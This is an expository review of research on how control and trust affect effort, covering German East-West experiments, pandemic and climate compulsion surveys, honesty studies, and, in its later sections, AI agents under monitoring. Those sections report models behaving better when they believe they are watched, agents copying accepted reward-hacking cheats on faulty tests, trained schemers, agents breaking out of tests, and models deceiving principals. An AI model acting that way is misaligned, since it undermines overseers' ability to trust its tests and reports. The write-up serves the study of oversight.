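$$60s + 5(1-s) - 30 > 10, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad s > \frac{7}{11} \approx 64\%$$

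If an employer hires at random from a population in which 40% are fair, she loses 3 points per worker by giving them discretion. If past records let her hire a group in which 80% are fair, she earns 19. The high wage matters because a fair worker who is paid poorly has little to repay, but it would be wasted on a tightly controlled worker.

This also helps explain why one-off gifts have so little effect. A raise can increase effort only among people who already have some goodwill, and without selection, it goes equally to those who have none.

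Reputation also changes how selfish people behave. Suppose hard work costs a worker 10 points and a good record gets him a job worth 20 points more in the next round. Even if he feels no gratitude, he should work hard as long as the chance of another round is above one half. Fehr, Goette and Zehnder argue that a limited amount of fairness can therefore have large effects in long-term jobs, because selfish workers imitate fair ones to keep earning good wages.

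This kind of imitation should stop once workers have no future with their employer to protect. In the experiments that Engelmann and Ortmann cite, workers who stayed with the same employer worked harder than those who kept changing employers, and their effort dropped towards the end.

Fair workers still matter despite the drop. If everyone knew that all workers were selfish, no employer would pay a high wage in the last round, so no worker would have a reason to work hard in the round before it, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round. Because some workers are fair, an employer can reasonably pay well until the end, and a selfish worker gains by appearing fair.

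## How reactions to control and trust differ between societies

The share of people who reciprocate trust or resent control may depend on where they grew up, so a policy that works in one country could fail in another. Germany is an unusually good place to test this because it was divided into two states for four decades, and the eastern state monitored and restricted its citizens far more closely than the western one did.

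### A game between East and West Germans

For *State Coercion and Control Aversion*, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) had 721 working graduates play a game online in February 2011. They used the office-cleaning game from their comparison of laboratory and internet experiments, with effort levels from 1 to 10, an optional minimum of 2 or 3, and ten rounds with changing partners. Agents answered by the strategy method. The instructions never mentioned East or West. To save money, they paid only four participants, drawn by lottery, an average of €376 each.

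The main results come from the 532 participants who had always lived in the same part of Germany. The table compares those born in the 1980s, who were children when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, with people born earlier.

| Agents | Effort when free | Minimum of 2 | Minimum of 3 | Reaction to the minimum of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, born before 1980 | 3.58 | 4.10 | 4.50 | +0.07 |
| West, born before 1980 | 3.86 | 3.86 | 3.79 | −0.82 |
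| East, born in the 1980s | 3.33 | 3.49 | 3.63 | −0.44 |
| West, born in the 1980s | 3.07 | 3.28 | 3.57 | −0.47 |

The last column leaves out the disciplining effect by counting any free choice below 3 as 3. A negative number therefore means that agents withdrew effort they would have given freely. Across both age groups, West Germans withdrew about 0.4 levels more than East Germans. The gap was large among older people (p = 0.002) and absent among younger ones (p = 0.93).

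Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer had expected East Germans to give less than West Germans when free to choose, because earlier research had found that they showed less initiative at work, but there was no significant difference. Older East and West Germans gave similar amounts when unrestricted, and the minimum of 3 had a disciplining effect of roughly 0.8 levels on both groups, but they reacted differently to being restricted. The gap between Zurich and Jena, by contrast, arose largely because agents in Jena offered less to begin with.

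A third of older West Germans gave less under control in most rounds, compared with 12% of older East Germans. Those who did react cut their effort by similar amounts in both groups. Surprise at being controlled doesn't explain the difference, since agents in both parts of the country expected about 70% of principals to choose the highest minimum.

Control probably did not reduce principals' earnings, even with older West Germans. It left average effort almost unchanged, and with these payoffs a principal gains more when a selfish agent raises effort from 1 to 3 than she loses when a resentful agent lowers it from 7 to 5.

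### Was it the political system?

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, ran a vast network of informers, and anyone who failed to denounce a fellow citizen risked up to five years in prison. Schools taught obedience, and people who disobeyed lost their chance of a university place. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer argue that people who live under constant control get used to it. People in such a society may also underestimate how many others dislike the control, because nobody dares to say so.

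In their 2020 version, they treat the division of the country as a natural experiment that assigned people to one system or the other almost at random. They support this with the two age groups, since a gap caused by an older regional culture should also appear among people who grew up after reunification. They also looked at the older agents who had moved, ten from East to West and nine from West to East. These people reacted to control like those they had grown up with, not like their new neighbours. This fits the idea that early experience has lasting effects, but nineteen people is a very small sample, and those who move may be unusual.

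People were not randomly assigned to East and West Germany. The economists Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann showed that the East already had fewer self-employed people and a larger working class long before communist rule. About one in five East Germans then left for the West before the border closed in 1961. Those who left were better educated and more often self-employed than those who stayed, and they may also have been the people who disliked control.

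Schmelz, Bowles and Ziegelmeyer (2023), in *Institutions affect preferences*, accept this criticism and analyse the same experiment differently. They compare older with younger East Germans, who share the same regional history and mostly descend from people who stayed. To allow for the effect of age, they use the difference between older and younger West Germans. With the figures in the table, the effect of liberalisation on aversion to the minimum of 3 is

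$$\underbrace{(0.44 + 0.07)}_{\text{East: younger minus older}} + \underbrace{(0.82 - 0.47)}_{\text{West: older minus younger}} \approx 0.9 \text{ levels}$$

This is a better argument, but about two fifths of the effect comes from the West, where the political system did not change. The calculation assumes that East Germans would have grown more averse to control with age, as West Germans seem to have done, yet the difference between the two West German age groups was not statistically significant. Judging by the standard errors in the 2020 version, the East German part has a margin of error of about 0.6 levels, so on its own it could be zero. The total is significant, with a margin of about 0.8. Only 47 older East Germans played as agents in the first round, and the last round has usable choices from 25.

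The sample of graduates raises another problem. The East German state kept nonconformists out of university, so the oldest East German graduates in the sample may tolerate control partly because they already did when they were admitted, and not only because the state made them more tolerant of it. Schmelz and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction, since older East Germans had lived in a liberal democracy for twenty years by 2011 and may have become less tolerant of control.

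The political system changed at the same time as the economy, the schools, the chance to travel and almost everything else. The experiment makes it likely that growing up in East Germany reduced control aversion, but it doesn't show which part of life there was responsible. Schmelz and colleagues suspect that collectivism played a role. About a fifth of agents in each group chose the equal split of 7 when free. Under control, nearly all the younger East Germans of these agents dropped to the minimum, while most of the older ones still chose 7. Perhaps the older ones wanted an equal outcome however the principal behaved, and saw a minimum as a fair way to stop others from shirking.

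A further online experiment with students compared Jena and Magdeburg in the East with Heidelberg and Oldenburg in the West. Control aversion was slightly stronger in the western cities, but the difference was not significant, which fits the finding that the gap has closed among the young. Paying everyone instead of a few lottery winners did not meaningfully change how agents reacted, so the lottery probably did not distort the main results.

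### Zurich, Jena and Trento again

These findings make East German culture a less likely explanation for the weak hidden costs of control in Jena. The students there were young, and young East Germans seem to react to control much as West Germans do.

The comparison with Trento is also weak evidence about culture. Ploner and colleagues found that Italian economics students were significantly less control-averse than German ones, but that students of other subjects did not differ between the two places. A national attitude to authority should appear among economics students and other students alike. The difference may come from who studies economics in each city, or from chance, because each group had few students.

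### Voluntary and compulsory COVID-19 measures

The pandemic let researchers study reactions to restrictions with much higher stakes than those in experimental games. *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies* (Schmelz, 2020) reports a spring 2020 survey of 4,799 Germans about a contact-tracing app, vaccination, masks, and limits on contacts and travel. Respondents rated from 0 to 4 how far they would agree to each measure if the government strongly recommended it, and how far they would agree if the government made it compulsory and checked.

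The app provoked the strongest reaction. If it was voluntary, 36% of respondents fully agreed to use it and 22% did not agree at all. If it was compulsory, 18% fully agreed and 41% did not agree at all. For any given measure, between 25% and 40% of respondents were control-averse, meaning they agreed less if it was compulsory, and roughly half gave the same answer in both cases. Compulsion did not noticeably raise average agreement for any of the five measures, even though people might be more willing to cooperate when they know that others must too.

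People who trusted the government were less control-averse, perhaps because they assumed it had good reasons for control, but people who thought most others could be trusted were more control-averse, perhaps because they saw less need for compulsion. Similarly, agents in the East-West game who expected strangers to be honest reacted more negatively to the minimum of 3.

Schmelz suggests that compulsion might meet less resistance in South Korea, where trust in government is high, than in Colombia, where it is low, and that it should concern Denmark and Norway because their citizens trust one another. These are reasonable guesses, but differences between individuals in one country need not hold between countries. Danes and Norwegians also tend to trust their governments, so the two effects would work in opposite directions there.

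Older people from the East were again less control-averse than older people from the West, except about masks. Schmelz attributes the exception to habit, since East Germans had experienced compulsory vaccination, surveillance and travel bans but not masks. The differences were small, about 15% of a standard deviation, and depend on the East-West comparison that Becker and his colleagues criticised. At the rate implied by the survey, the gap would take three generations to close, which is longer than the game suggests.

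### When support for compulsion fell

Schmelz and Bowles (2021), in *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, followed 2,653 of the respondents into the second lockdown that autumn. The share who fully agreed to compulsory vaccination fell from 44% to 28%, even though daily infections had risen about fifteenfold. Support for voluntary vaccination barely changed, so people had evidently turned against compulsion rather than the vaccine.

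People whose trust in public institutions had fallen were especially likely to withdraw their support. This finding comes from comparing the same people at two times, so it is better evidence that losing trust reduces support than the usual finding that distrustful people oppose vaccines. But the estimated effect was less than a third of what a comparison between different people would suggest, and average trust stayed high, so lost trust explains little of the overall decline in support.

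East Germans in this survey supported compulsory vaccination more than West Germans did, but voluntary vaccination less. Their lower control aversion may therefore partly reflect weaker support for voluntary vaccination, unlike in the game.

Schmelz and Bowles (2022) report in *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* that, by May 2021, only 3.3% of those still in the panel had opposed voluntary vaccination in all three surveys, while 16.5% had opposed compulsory vaccination in all three. Three quarters of the latter group had been willing to be vaccinated voluntarily in at least one survey. An early mandate might have turned passing doubts into lasting opposition, and a later one would have done less harm. In the May survey, 13% were undecided about voluntary vaccination. When asked about a mandate, about half of them were still undecided, and the rest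 split almost evenly between agreeing and refusing.

Answers to hypothetical questions can exaggerate resentment, as they did in Jena, but these surveys predicted the uptake of voluntary measures well. Of the respondents, 36% fully agreed to use a voluntary app, and people installed it on 37% of suitable phones. In May 2021, 73% of respondents were willing to have the vaccine voluntarily or had already had both doses, and 73% of German adults had received at least one dose by late July. Neither comparison shows what people would have done under a general mandate, and the questions deliberately asked how people felt about a measure, not whether they would obey. Someone who resents a vaccine mandate may still get vaccinated. The surveys are therefore good evidence that compulsion reduces goodwill, but they don't measure its net effect on vaccination.

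### From vaccines to heating

The most recent results, from *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2026), extend the method to climate policy. In April 2022, Schmelz and Bowles asked 3,306 Germans about using cars in city centres, short flights, meat, carbon-intensive products and room temperature. The average drop in agreement under compulsion was 52% larger than for the COVID-19 measures. For example, 43% fully agreed to keep their living rooms at 21°C or below if the government recommended it, but only 15% did if the government enforced the limit.

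People who believed that a measure worked usually minded compulsion less. Those convinced that masks and travel limits were effective agreed with them even more when they were compulsory. This fits Schnedler and Vadovic's finding that people accept control they regard as legitimate. Belief in the measure made no difference for meat and room temperature, perhaps because people see their diet and home as private. Schmelz and Bowles also presented the climate rules as a way to stop free-riders or as a shared moral duty, but neither framing helped.

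The best predictor of control aversion to the climate measures was the feeling that a rule "restricts my freedom". This seems to contradict the laboratory results, where agents hardly minded a minimum set by the rules or a third party. Respondents may have cited freedom as a respectable reason to oppose a rule they disliked anyway. The games may also have been too mild to reveal the motive, because having to give up 10 points restricts freedom far less than a government limit on what people eat.

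In Schmelz and Bowles's model, a temporary ban on petrol cars in cities makes some people resentful but also makes electric cars more common, and so cheaper to make and easier to charge. If the resentment is moderate, enough people switch to electric cars for the change to last after the ban ends. Schmelz and Bowles therefore don't conclude that governments should avoid bans.

### Trust, betrayal and lost wallets

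Researchers have compared trust and honesty across many more countries than they have compared control aversion. In their meta-analysis of the trust game, Johnson and Mislin found that principals in Africa sent less than principals in North America. Such a gap is hard to interpret, since a principal may send less because she expects little in return, dislikes risk of any kind, or particularly hates the thought of someone cheating her.

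Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, isolated the last of these motives in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. Participants could take a safe payment or a gamble that could leave them better or worse off, and they stated the lowest chance of a good result at which they would gamble. For some, another participant determined the result, and for others a random draw did, with the same payoffs. People generally demanded better odds when another person determined the result. A principal with this aversion might restrict an agent even if she expected to earn slightly more by trusting him, so low trust in a country doesn't prove that its people are untrustworthy.

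Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) measured honesty directly in *Civic honesty around the globe*. The researchers had assistants hand in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels and other institutions in 40 countries, and recorded whether the person who received each wallet emailed its owner. Overall, 40% did so when the wallet held no money and 51% when it held some, and money raised the rate in nearly every country. The rates varied greatly between countries, with Switzerland near the top and China at the bottom.

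The ranking is disputed because sending an email is only one way of being honest. Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement*, repeated the experiment in China and checked whether the wallets could be recovered. Few people sent an email, as before, but many more had kept the wallet safe. Yang and colleagues argue that people in collectivist societies are more inclined to look after a lost wallet than to contact a stranger. This weakens the comparison between countries but not the finding about money, since people's email habits were the same whether or not the wallet contained money.

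Even within Germany, honesty and generosity have not followed the same pattern as control aversion. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer cite research that found East German students less generous to strangers than West German students both five and twenty years after reunification. Another experiment found more cheating among East Berliners than West Berliners, but no such difference between East and West Germans in two other cities. A country's record on trust or honesty is therefore a poor guide to how its people react to control.

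### Populations still to study

The closest thing to a worldwide comparison of control aversion is *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, in which Freundt and Herz tested how much people in nine countries value making a choice themselves when doing so brings them no other benefit. This is slightly different from control aversion, because someone can enjoy choosing without punishing a principal who limits his choice. Many people did value choosing for themselves, but how much they valued it varied greatly between countries. The differences were related to power distance, which is how far people accept unequal power, but not to individualism. This casts some doubt on the view that collectivism made older East Germans tolerant of control, although nine countries are too few to settle the matter.

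Experiments in which a principal restricts an agent have mostly used students in Western Europe and the United States. The East-West study added older professionals, but no Germans without degrees. Few such experiments have been run in Africa, Asia, Latin America or other formerly communist countries, or with people who live under authoritarian governments today. The trials with Kenyan herders and Liberian drivers tested monitoring, and the Costa Rican executives faced fines rather than restrictions. Boly found similar results in Montreal and Ouagadougou, which is a reason not to assume large differences between rich and poor countries, but he too studied monitoring rather than an imposed minimum.

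## Whether the findings apply to AI agents under monitoring

An AI agent is a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, that uses other software to carry out tasks such as writing and testing code, answering customers or searching documents. Companies usually limit which files and tools it can use. They also typically have another AI system review its actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). If AI agents reacted to these precautions as most students in Zurich reacted to a minimum, some of them would make the agents' work worse.

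For control to reduce an AI agent's effort in the same way, the agent must prefer less effort to more, all else equal. It must also have some willingness to do more than it has to, which control could then remove. Finally, it must take a restriction as a sign of distrust and respond by doing less.

A language model might not feel distrusted or resentful when it is controlled, yet still behave as if it did, because it learned from text written by people who do. Imitated resentment harms the principal as much as real resentment if it makes the work worse. But it would probably be less stable, since it would depend on how closely the situation resembled something in the training text.

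### Who pays for the effort

Human agents in Zurich gave up one of their own points for every point of effort. An AI agent's effort is mostly computation, such as longer reasoning or another round of checks, and somebody else pays for it. Talgam-Cohen points out in *Incentivizing Quality AI with Statistical and Adaptive Contracts* that when customers pay by the amount of text processed, the company running the service may be tempted to send their requests to a cheaper, weaker model without telling them. In that case the company would be shirking, rather than the AI agent, and the company would keep the savings.

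Principals can also buy more effort from an AI agent directly, whereas the office owner has to hope the cleaner will provide it. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran two models on 60 tasks with checkable results, for a total of 240 runs. Describing incentives in the instructions had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). Allocating more computing resources raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60% to 100%, at almost five times the cost. With so few runs, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the wording, but there is no sign that the agents were holding back effort until offered an incentive.

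An AI agent still has some discretion, because it can stop early or skip a check that would help someone else. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied this with costs in points. The agent can answer an easy question for 0.35 points, or give that up and pay a fee *k* to find out which option is dangerous for another agent. In the simplest version, finding the danger secures a team reward worth 1 point in total, of which the agent gets a share α. A selfish agent should look for the danger only if

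$$\alpha > 0.35 + k$$

With a fee of 0.10, it needs more than 45% of the reward. The team as a whole gains whenever the fee is below 0.65.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule almost exactly. It always looked for the danger when doing so would slightly raise its own score, and never when doing so would slightly lower it. Two Anthropic models were more generous. Claude Fable 5 looked for the danger in 97.9% of the decisions where this lowered its own score, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%. Both had correctly identified which choice would give them the higher score, and their written explanations sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

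This help was inconsistent, though it looks like the kind of goodwill that control could destroy. Opus 4.8 helped in only 14.8% of the cases where it would lose very few points by helping, so it must have helped more often when it would lose more. A person who weighed their own loss against someone else's safety would help more often when the loss was smaller. In a fuller version of the game, where the agents also had to pass on the warning and use it, Fable 5 looked for the danger 56% of the time when it lost no points by looking and 6% when it lost 0.15. The points were also just numbers in the instructions, which the models could not keep or spend.

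### Generosity in trust games

Several researchers have had language models play the trust game, which gives a better idea of how generous the models are when they are under no obligation. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard in the winter of 2023–24 and compared them with 82 women from an earlier experiment. Each player started with 12 points. The principal could send the agent 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, which were tripled, and the agent could then return any part of his total.

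The table shows the average share of points that each side passed on in the one-round game. Ou and colleagues told the models to play selfishly, told them to play unselfishly, or gave them neither instruction. They sorted the people by how much each person had given away in a separate task.

| | People | ChatGPT-4 | Claude | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent, everyone or no instruction | about half | about half | about half | about half |
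| Returned, everyone or no instruction | 17% | 32% | 23% | 27% |
| Sent, selfish | 49% | 23% | 20% | 49% |
| Returned, selfish | 18% | 7% | 0% | 17% |
| Sent, unselfish | 66% | 73% | 87% | 66% |
| Returned, unselfish | 20% | 50% | 38% | 37% |

Without instructions, the models repaid trust at a higher rate than people did. If the principal sends 8 points, the agent has 36. The principal would then get about 6 points back at the rate people returned them, losing 2, but between 8 and 12 at the models' rates.

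However, telling a model to be selfish or unselfish changed its choices 2 to 2.5 times as much as switching to a different model did. The people's choices varied less between the two groups, especially when repaying. A model's generosity therefore seems to depend heavily on the role it is given.

The models also hardly responded to how the other player treated them. In a version with six rounds, human principals sent about 14 percentage points more after an agent had returned 10 percentage points more. Without instructions, ChatGPT-4 and Bard did not adjust what they sent, and Claude sent about 2 percentage points less. If these models were generous but not reciprocal, restricting them would have done little to make them less generous.

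The method makes even this uncertain. Each request produced 30 one-round games in which the same model wrote both players' moves. The model was therefore not trusting anyone, and may only have been describing how such games usually go.

*Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan, 2025) avoided this problem by pairing each model with a simple program. The model played the principal for ten rounds, with $10 to send or keep each time. The program always returned the same share of the tripled sum, either none, half or all of it. When it returned everything, a model that always sent $10 ended up with $300, while one that never sent anything had $100. The table shows the models' average earnings in that case.

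| Model | Told to maximise profit | Told to be helpful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $210 | $222 |
| o1-mini | $100 | $237 |
| o3-mini | $120 | $288 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $225 | $270 |

OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 all write out their reasoning before answering. Told to maximise profit, o1-mini treated the ten rounds as one and reasoned that the agent would keep everything, so it sent nothing. DeepSeek-R1 considered sending a small sum first to see what came back, and Li and colleagues credit it with better planning. This approach was less useful when the program returned nothing, since o1-mini and o3-mini then earned the maximum and DeepSeek-R1 slightly less.

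Models also differed widely in other experiments. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, report that GPT-4o cooperated too much and responded little to incentives, while o3-mini came closer to maximising its payoff. They also propose a way to train models towards either self-interested or moral preferences, so a developer could largely choose how generous a model is. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models and nearly 52,000 trials. The models behaved similarly in competitive games but differed in how much they cooperated, across companies and across generations. A result for one model may therefore not hold for its successor, and much stronger models have since replaced all those in the trust games.

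### Reading a restriction as distrust

Language models can describe a restriction as a sign of distrust, since people often write about restrictions that way. It is harder to tell whether this affects their work. Falk and Kosfeld asked their human agents what control meant to them, but a model's answer to that question may be very weak evidence.

Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, compared models' stated trust with their behavior. They used GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, pairing each model with a copy of itself. They first tried to build trust between the two, for example through friendly conversation or by telling one that the two had worked together for a long time. Then they gave one model a questionnaire that psychologists use for close relationships, offered it investments that depended on the other's honesty,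 and checked how easily the other could persuade it.

The models' answers to the questionnaire were either almost unrelated to their behaviour or strongly related to it in the wrong direction. After some small talk, GPT-4o reported trusting its partner much more, but Buyl and colleagues suspect that it was mostly being agreeable. People's complaints about control are also an imperfect guide to their effort, as the experiment in Vienna showed, but the gap between answers and behaviour seems to be wider in these models.

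For the findings to apply, the agent must also be able to learn something about the principal from the restriction. When a manager locks the storeroom, her employee learns what she thinks of him, because she could have left it open. Many of an AI agent's restrictions come from the company that built it and apply to every customer, so they reveal nothing about the person who assigned the task. They resemble the minimum set by the rules of the Zurich experiment. Agents under that minimum were at least as generous as agents whose principal had chosen not to restrict them.

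An AI agent that starts every task without memory of the previous one also has no relationship that a restriction could damage. This may be changing; Su notes that personal AI agents now often keep their own account, mailbox and long-term memory, so they build up a history with one principal. If such an agent had worked unsupervised for a year and its principal suddenly cut its permissions, the situation would be much closer to those in which people took offence.

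### Famous games and imaginary points

A language model could easily play Falk and Kosfeld's game, but the result would be hard to interpret. Many websites and textbooks discuss their article, so most models' training data probably include an account of it. A model might give less when a minimum is imposed because it has learned that the students in Zurich did. When o1-mini sent nothing in the trust game, it likewise gave the textbook solution.

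The same doubt applies to a 2025 experiment by Samuel Kirshner, Yiwen Pan and Jason Wu, which Malenfant describes. Language models acting as principals chose among incentive, trust and bonus contracts, much as people had in the experiment by Fehr, Klein and Schmidt. A model that chose the bonus contract might have worked out its advantages or merely reproduced them from its training data. The experiment also tested how models design contracts, and models that do this like people may still react differently from people when someone restricts them.

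Researchers can disguise a well-known game by changing its numbers and story, though a capable model may still recognise the structure. It is harder to make the points matter to the model. A language model playing for points is always in the same position as the students in Jena who played for imaginary money, and those students showed larger hidden costs of control than students who were paid.

In a written game, a model's familiarity with the published results and the imaginary payoffs would both make hidden costs more likely to appear. If the model gave less when a minimum was imposed, that would be weak evidence that it would do worse work under a real restriction. Finding that it gave just as much would be more informative, because both influences favor the opposite result.

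### Working while watched

AI agents are monitored more often than they are held to a required minimum, so their reaction to being watched matters more in practice. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) had copies of GPT-5.2 debate whether AI is conscious. The debaters' vocabulary became more varied when they were told that researchers were watching and evaluating them, and somewhat less so when they were told the observer was an automated system. The experiment shows only that a model's style can depend on who it is told is watching, since varied vocabulary doesn't measure the quality or honesty of its work.

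*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) found that models deliberately given certain traits complied with company rules more when monitored than when unmonitored. This is a disciplining effect, not a hidden cost. The result shows that the effect can occur in models given these traits, but not how common it is in the models people use.

Neither experiment found that monitoring made an AI agent's work worse. But if a model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching, tests of its behaviour are harder to trust. A model's recognition that it may be in a test, whether stated or inferred, is called evaluation awareness. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases.

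Considering the possibility need not change what a model does. In the worst case, though, a model would do its best work whenever it recognised a test, restricted or not. Suppose that a restriction otherwise lowers the quality of its work by *d*, and that it recognises a share *e* of tests. An experiment would then find an average loss of only

$$(1-e)\,d$$

With *e* at 96%, a true loss of 5 points would show up as 0.2 points. Detecting it would take about 600 times as many runs as detecting the full 5 points, because the number of runs needed grows with the square of the factor by which the effect shrinks.

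Another difficulty with experiments on control is that the restriction itself may make a model suspect a test. A model might work harder because an odd minimum made it suspicious, and the experimenter would mistake the extra effort for the disciplining effect of control. Complete freedom could look just as suspicious to a model that normally works under tight limits. If that model also worked harder, the hidden costs of control would seem larger than they are. Experimenters therefore need to check how often the model suspects a test in each condition.

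### Copying an accepted cheat

An AI agent can also follow the example of other agents that broke rules without being punished. Such examples had a very large effect in Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the automated tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The agents could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but the instructions forbade them to write code whose only purpose was to pass the faulty test.

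Most of the experiments used a model called GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. The model, the rule against cheating and the type of task were the same throughout.

These agents resemble the conformists in Sliwka's model, who behave as they think others do. Vaid likewise compares them to people who break a rule after seeing others break it with approval. But the agents could also see in the record how to pass a test that honest code could not pass, and they may simply have copied a method that worked.

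There is evidence for both explanations. When the record was empty and agents had no example to copy, 30 of 68 cheated if one sentence told them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw these cheats went on to cheat. When a record first marked a cheat as accepted and then added that an audit had reversed the decision, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

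The effect also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. People differ in how readily they conform, so an employer's staff rarely all react in the same way. A thousand copies of one model may do so, and a reaction that would be a minor nuisance among people could then affect all of a company's work at once.

Vaid's results show that an AI agent can behave very differently depending on what the principal seems to tolerate. The agents behaved worst when the checks let cheating through, which does not support the idea that distrusting agents makes them less trustworthy. Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after a second. Someone who monitors AI agents should therefore reject any cheating, remove it from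 the shared record, and tell the other agents why.

### Stories about untrustworthy AI

Distrust of AI could also become self-fulfilling through the text that models learn from. If much of that text portrays AI systems as deceitful, a model might learn to behave that way. Ghoshal and Moran raise a similar worry about managers who expect opportunism. One condition that Ferraro and colleagues set for such effects is that people know of the theory, and this is easy to meet for language models because the theory is in their training text.

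This would differ from a reaction to control. The text would shape the model before any principal gave it a task, so the model would behave badly even if everyone trusted it. Lifting restrictions would remedy bad behaviour that the restrictions themselves caused, but here it would not help and could do harm.

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues provide some evidence that text can have this kind of influence. They gave a model new values, such as treating rules as a means to an end, by training it on artificial documents and then training it further. The documents described the values and did not portray AI as untrustworthy, so the result makes the worry plausible but does not confirm it.

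An experiment could separate the two processes by training one copy of a model on stories in which AI systems deserve trust and another on stories in which they don't. Both copies would then do the same work, with and without a restriction. If the second copy did worse in both conditions, the cause would be the stories rather than the restriction. If it did worse only when restricted, training on the stories would have made it react badly to control, much as human writing about distrustful bosses might.

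### Whether to extend trust to AI systems

Those who argue for trust mostly point to its benefits. Li and colleagues write that AI systems will fail unless users trust them. Buyl and colleagues hope that AI agents will develop trust in one another, since people who trust their partners can work together for longer. However, their own results made them worry about agents that are too easy to persuade. Su makes the most practical proposal, to treat an AI agent somewhat like an employee, giving it more authority and resources as it builds a verified record of good work. Su avoids claiming that AI agents have needs or feelings.

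The proposal resembles the good jobs that employers in Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt's experiment offered to workers with good records. It bases trust on evidence, so it does not require the agent to be grateful. But an agent that can tell when someone is checking can build up an excellent record without deserving it.

Others put oversight first. AISI argues that tracking what AI agents are doing is more important because developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. Ritika Verma of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, goes further in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026), arguing that nobody can contain an agent they cannot see. She writes that AI companies tightened their restrictions after agents broke out of tests and reached real systems in the summer of 2026, but argues that the ability to detect a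 loss of control has not kept pace.

Agency theory gives some reasons for caution. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares training rewards to an incomplete contract. The rewards cannot specify everything the developer wants, so even the developer can't be sure what the model is pursuing. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) adds that when one AI agent delegates work to another, the first often cannot see what the second is doing or easily check it. It also cites evidence that language models may disclose information selectively, or deceive, when their objectives conflict with the principal's.

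Friebel and colleagues' formula for the bakery checklists helps to compare the two positions. It weighs a check's cost and the damage it does through resentment (θ) against the harm it prevents. Suppose that checking an AI agent's work costs $2 a task and catches half of all serious failures, each of which would cost $1 million. The check is worthwhile if more than one task in 250,000 would end in such a failure. If the check also reduced the value of the agent's work by $20 a task, that threshold would rise to about one task in 23,000.

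Even a substantial hidden cost would therefore rarely justify removing the check on an agent with access to a bank's payment system. It could easily justify removing the check on an agent that drafts routine emails, where a failure might cost a few dollars. Nobody has measured θ for AI agents, and it may be zero. The cost of checking and the delays it causes are better arguments for trust than reciprocity is.

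### A Falk and Kosfeld test for AI agents

To measure the hidden cost of control in AI agents, researchers would need to adapt Falk and Kosfeld's design to real work. They might ask an agent to find errors in a long contract in which they had planted 40 of varying difficulty. The required minimum could be 5, low enough that the agent would nearly always exceed it when left alone. The agent would work under one of three conditions:

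- The principal, who could have left the agent free, requires at least 5 errors.
- A rule that the principal did not choose requires at least 5 errors.
- The principal could have required 5 errors but sets no minimum.

The instructions should otherwise match in length and tone, and people who don't know the condition should judge the quality of the work.

The minimum set by a rule matters even more here than in the Zurich experiments. Language models learn in training to follow instructions, so one that reads "at least 5" may conclude that the principal wants about 5. It would then stop early without any resentment.

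| Quality compared with no minimum | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Lower under both minimums | The agent treats the minimum as a target |
| Lower only when the principal chose it | The agent responds to the principal's decision, as people did in Zurich |
| Higher under both minimums | The minimum disciplines the agent |
| The same in all three | Any hidden cost is absent, very small or masked by evaluation awareness |

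If only the principal's choice lowered quality, the researchers could check how robust the reaction was by repeating the test with several models and many versions of the instructions. If quality dropped only when the instructions mentioned trust, or when the scene resembled a story about a bad boss, the reaction would look like imitation. A drop that persisted across different wordings, tasks and settings would be a problem for employers whatever its cause.

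The researchers should also make sure the agent cannot succeed without doing the work. Malenfant used an automatic method to improve the instructions given to Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and its team's success rate rose from 22% to 100%. But the model had almost stopped looking for dangers, relying instead on the pattern that the most attractive option was always the dangerous one. When Malenfant removed the pattern, the success rate fell to 12.5%. In the contract task, the planted errors should follow no pattern that lets an agent find them without reading.

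The test would be easier with AI agents than with people in one respect. Researchers can start the same model afresh in every condition, so they don't need the strategy method or a comparison between different agents.

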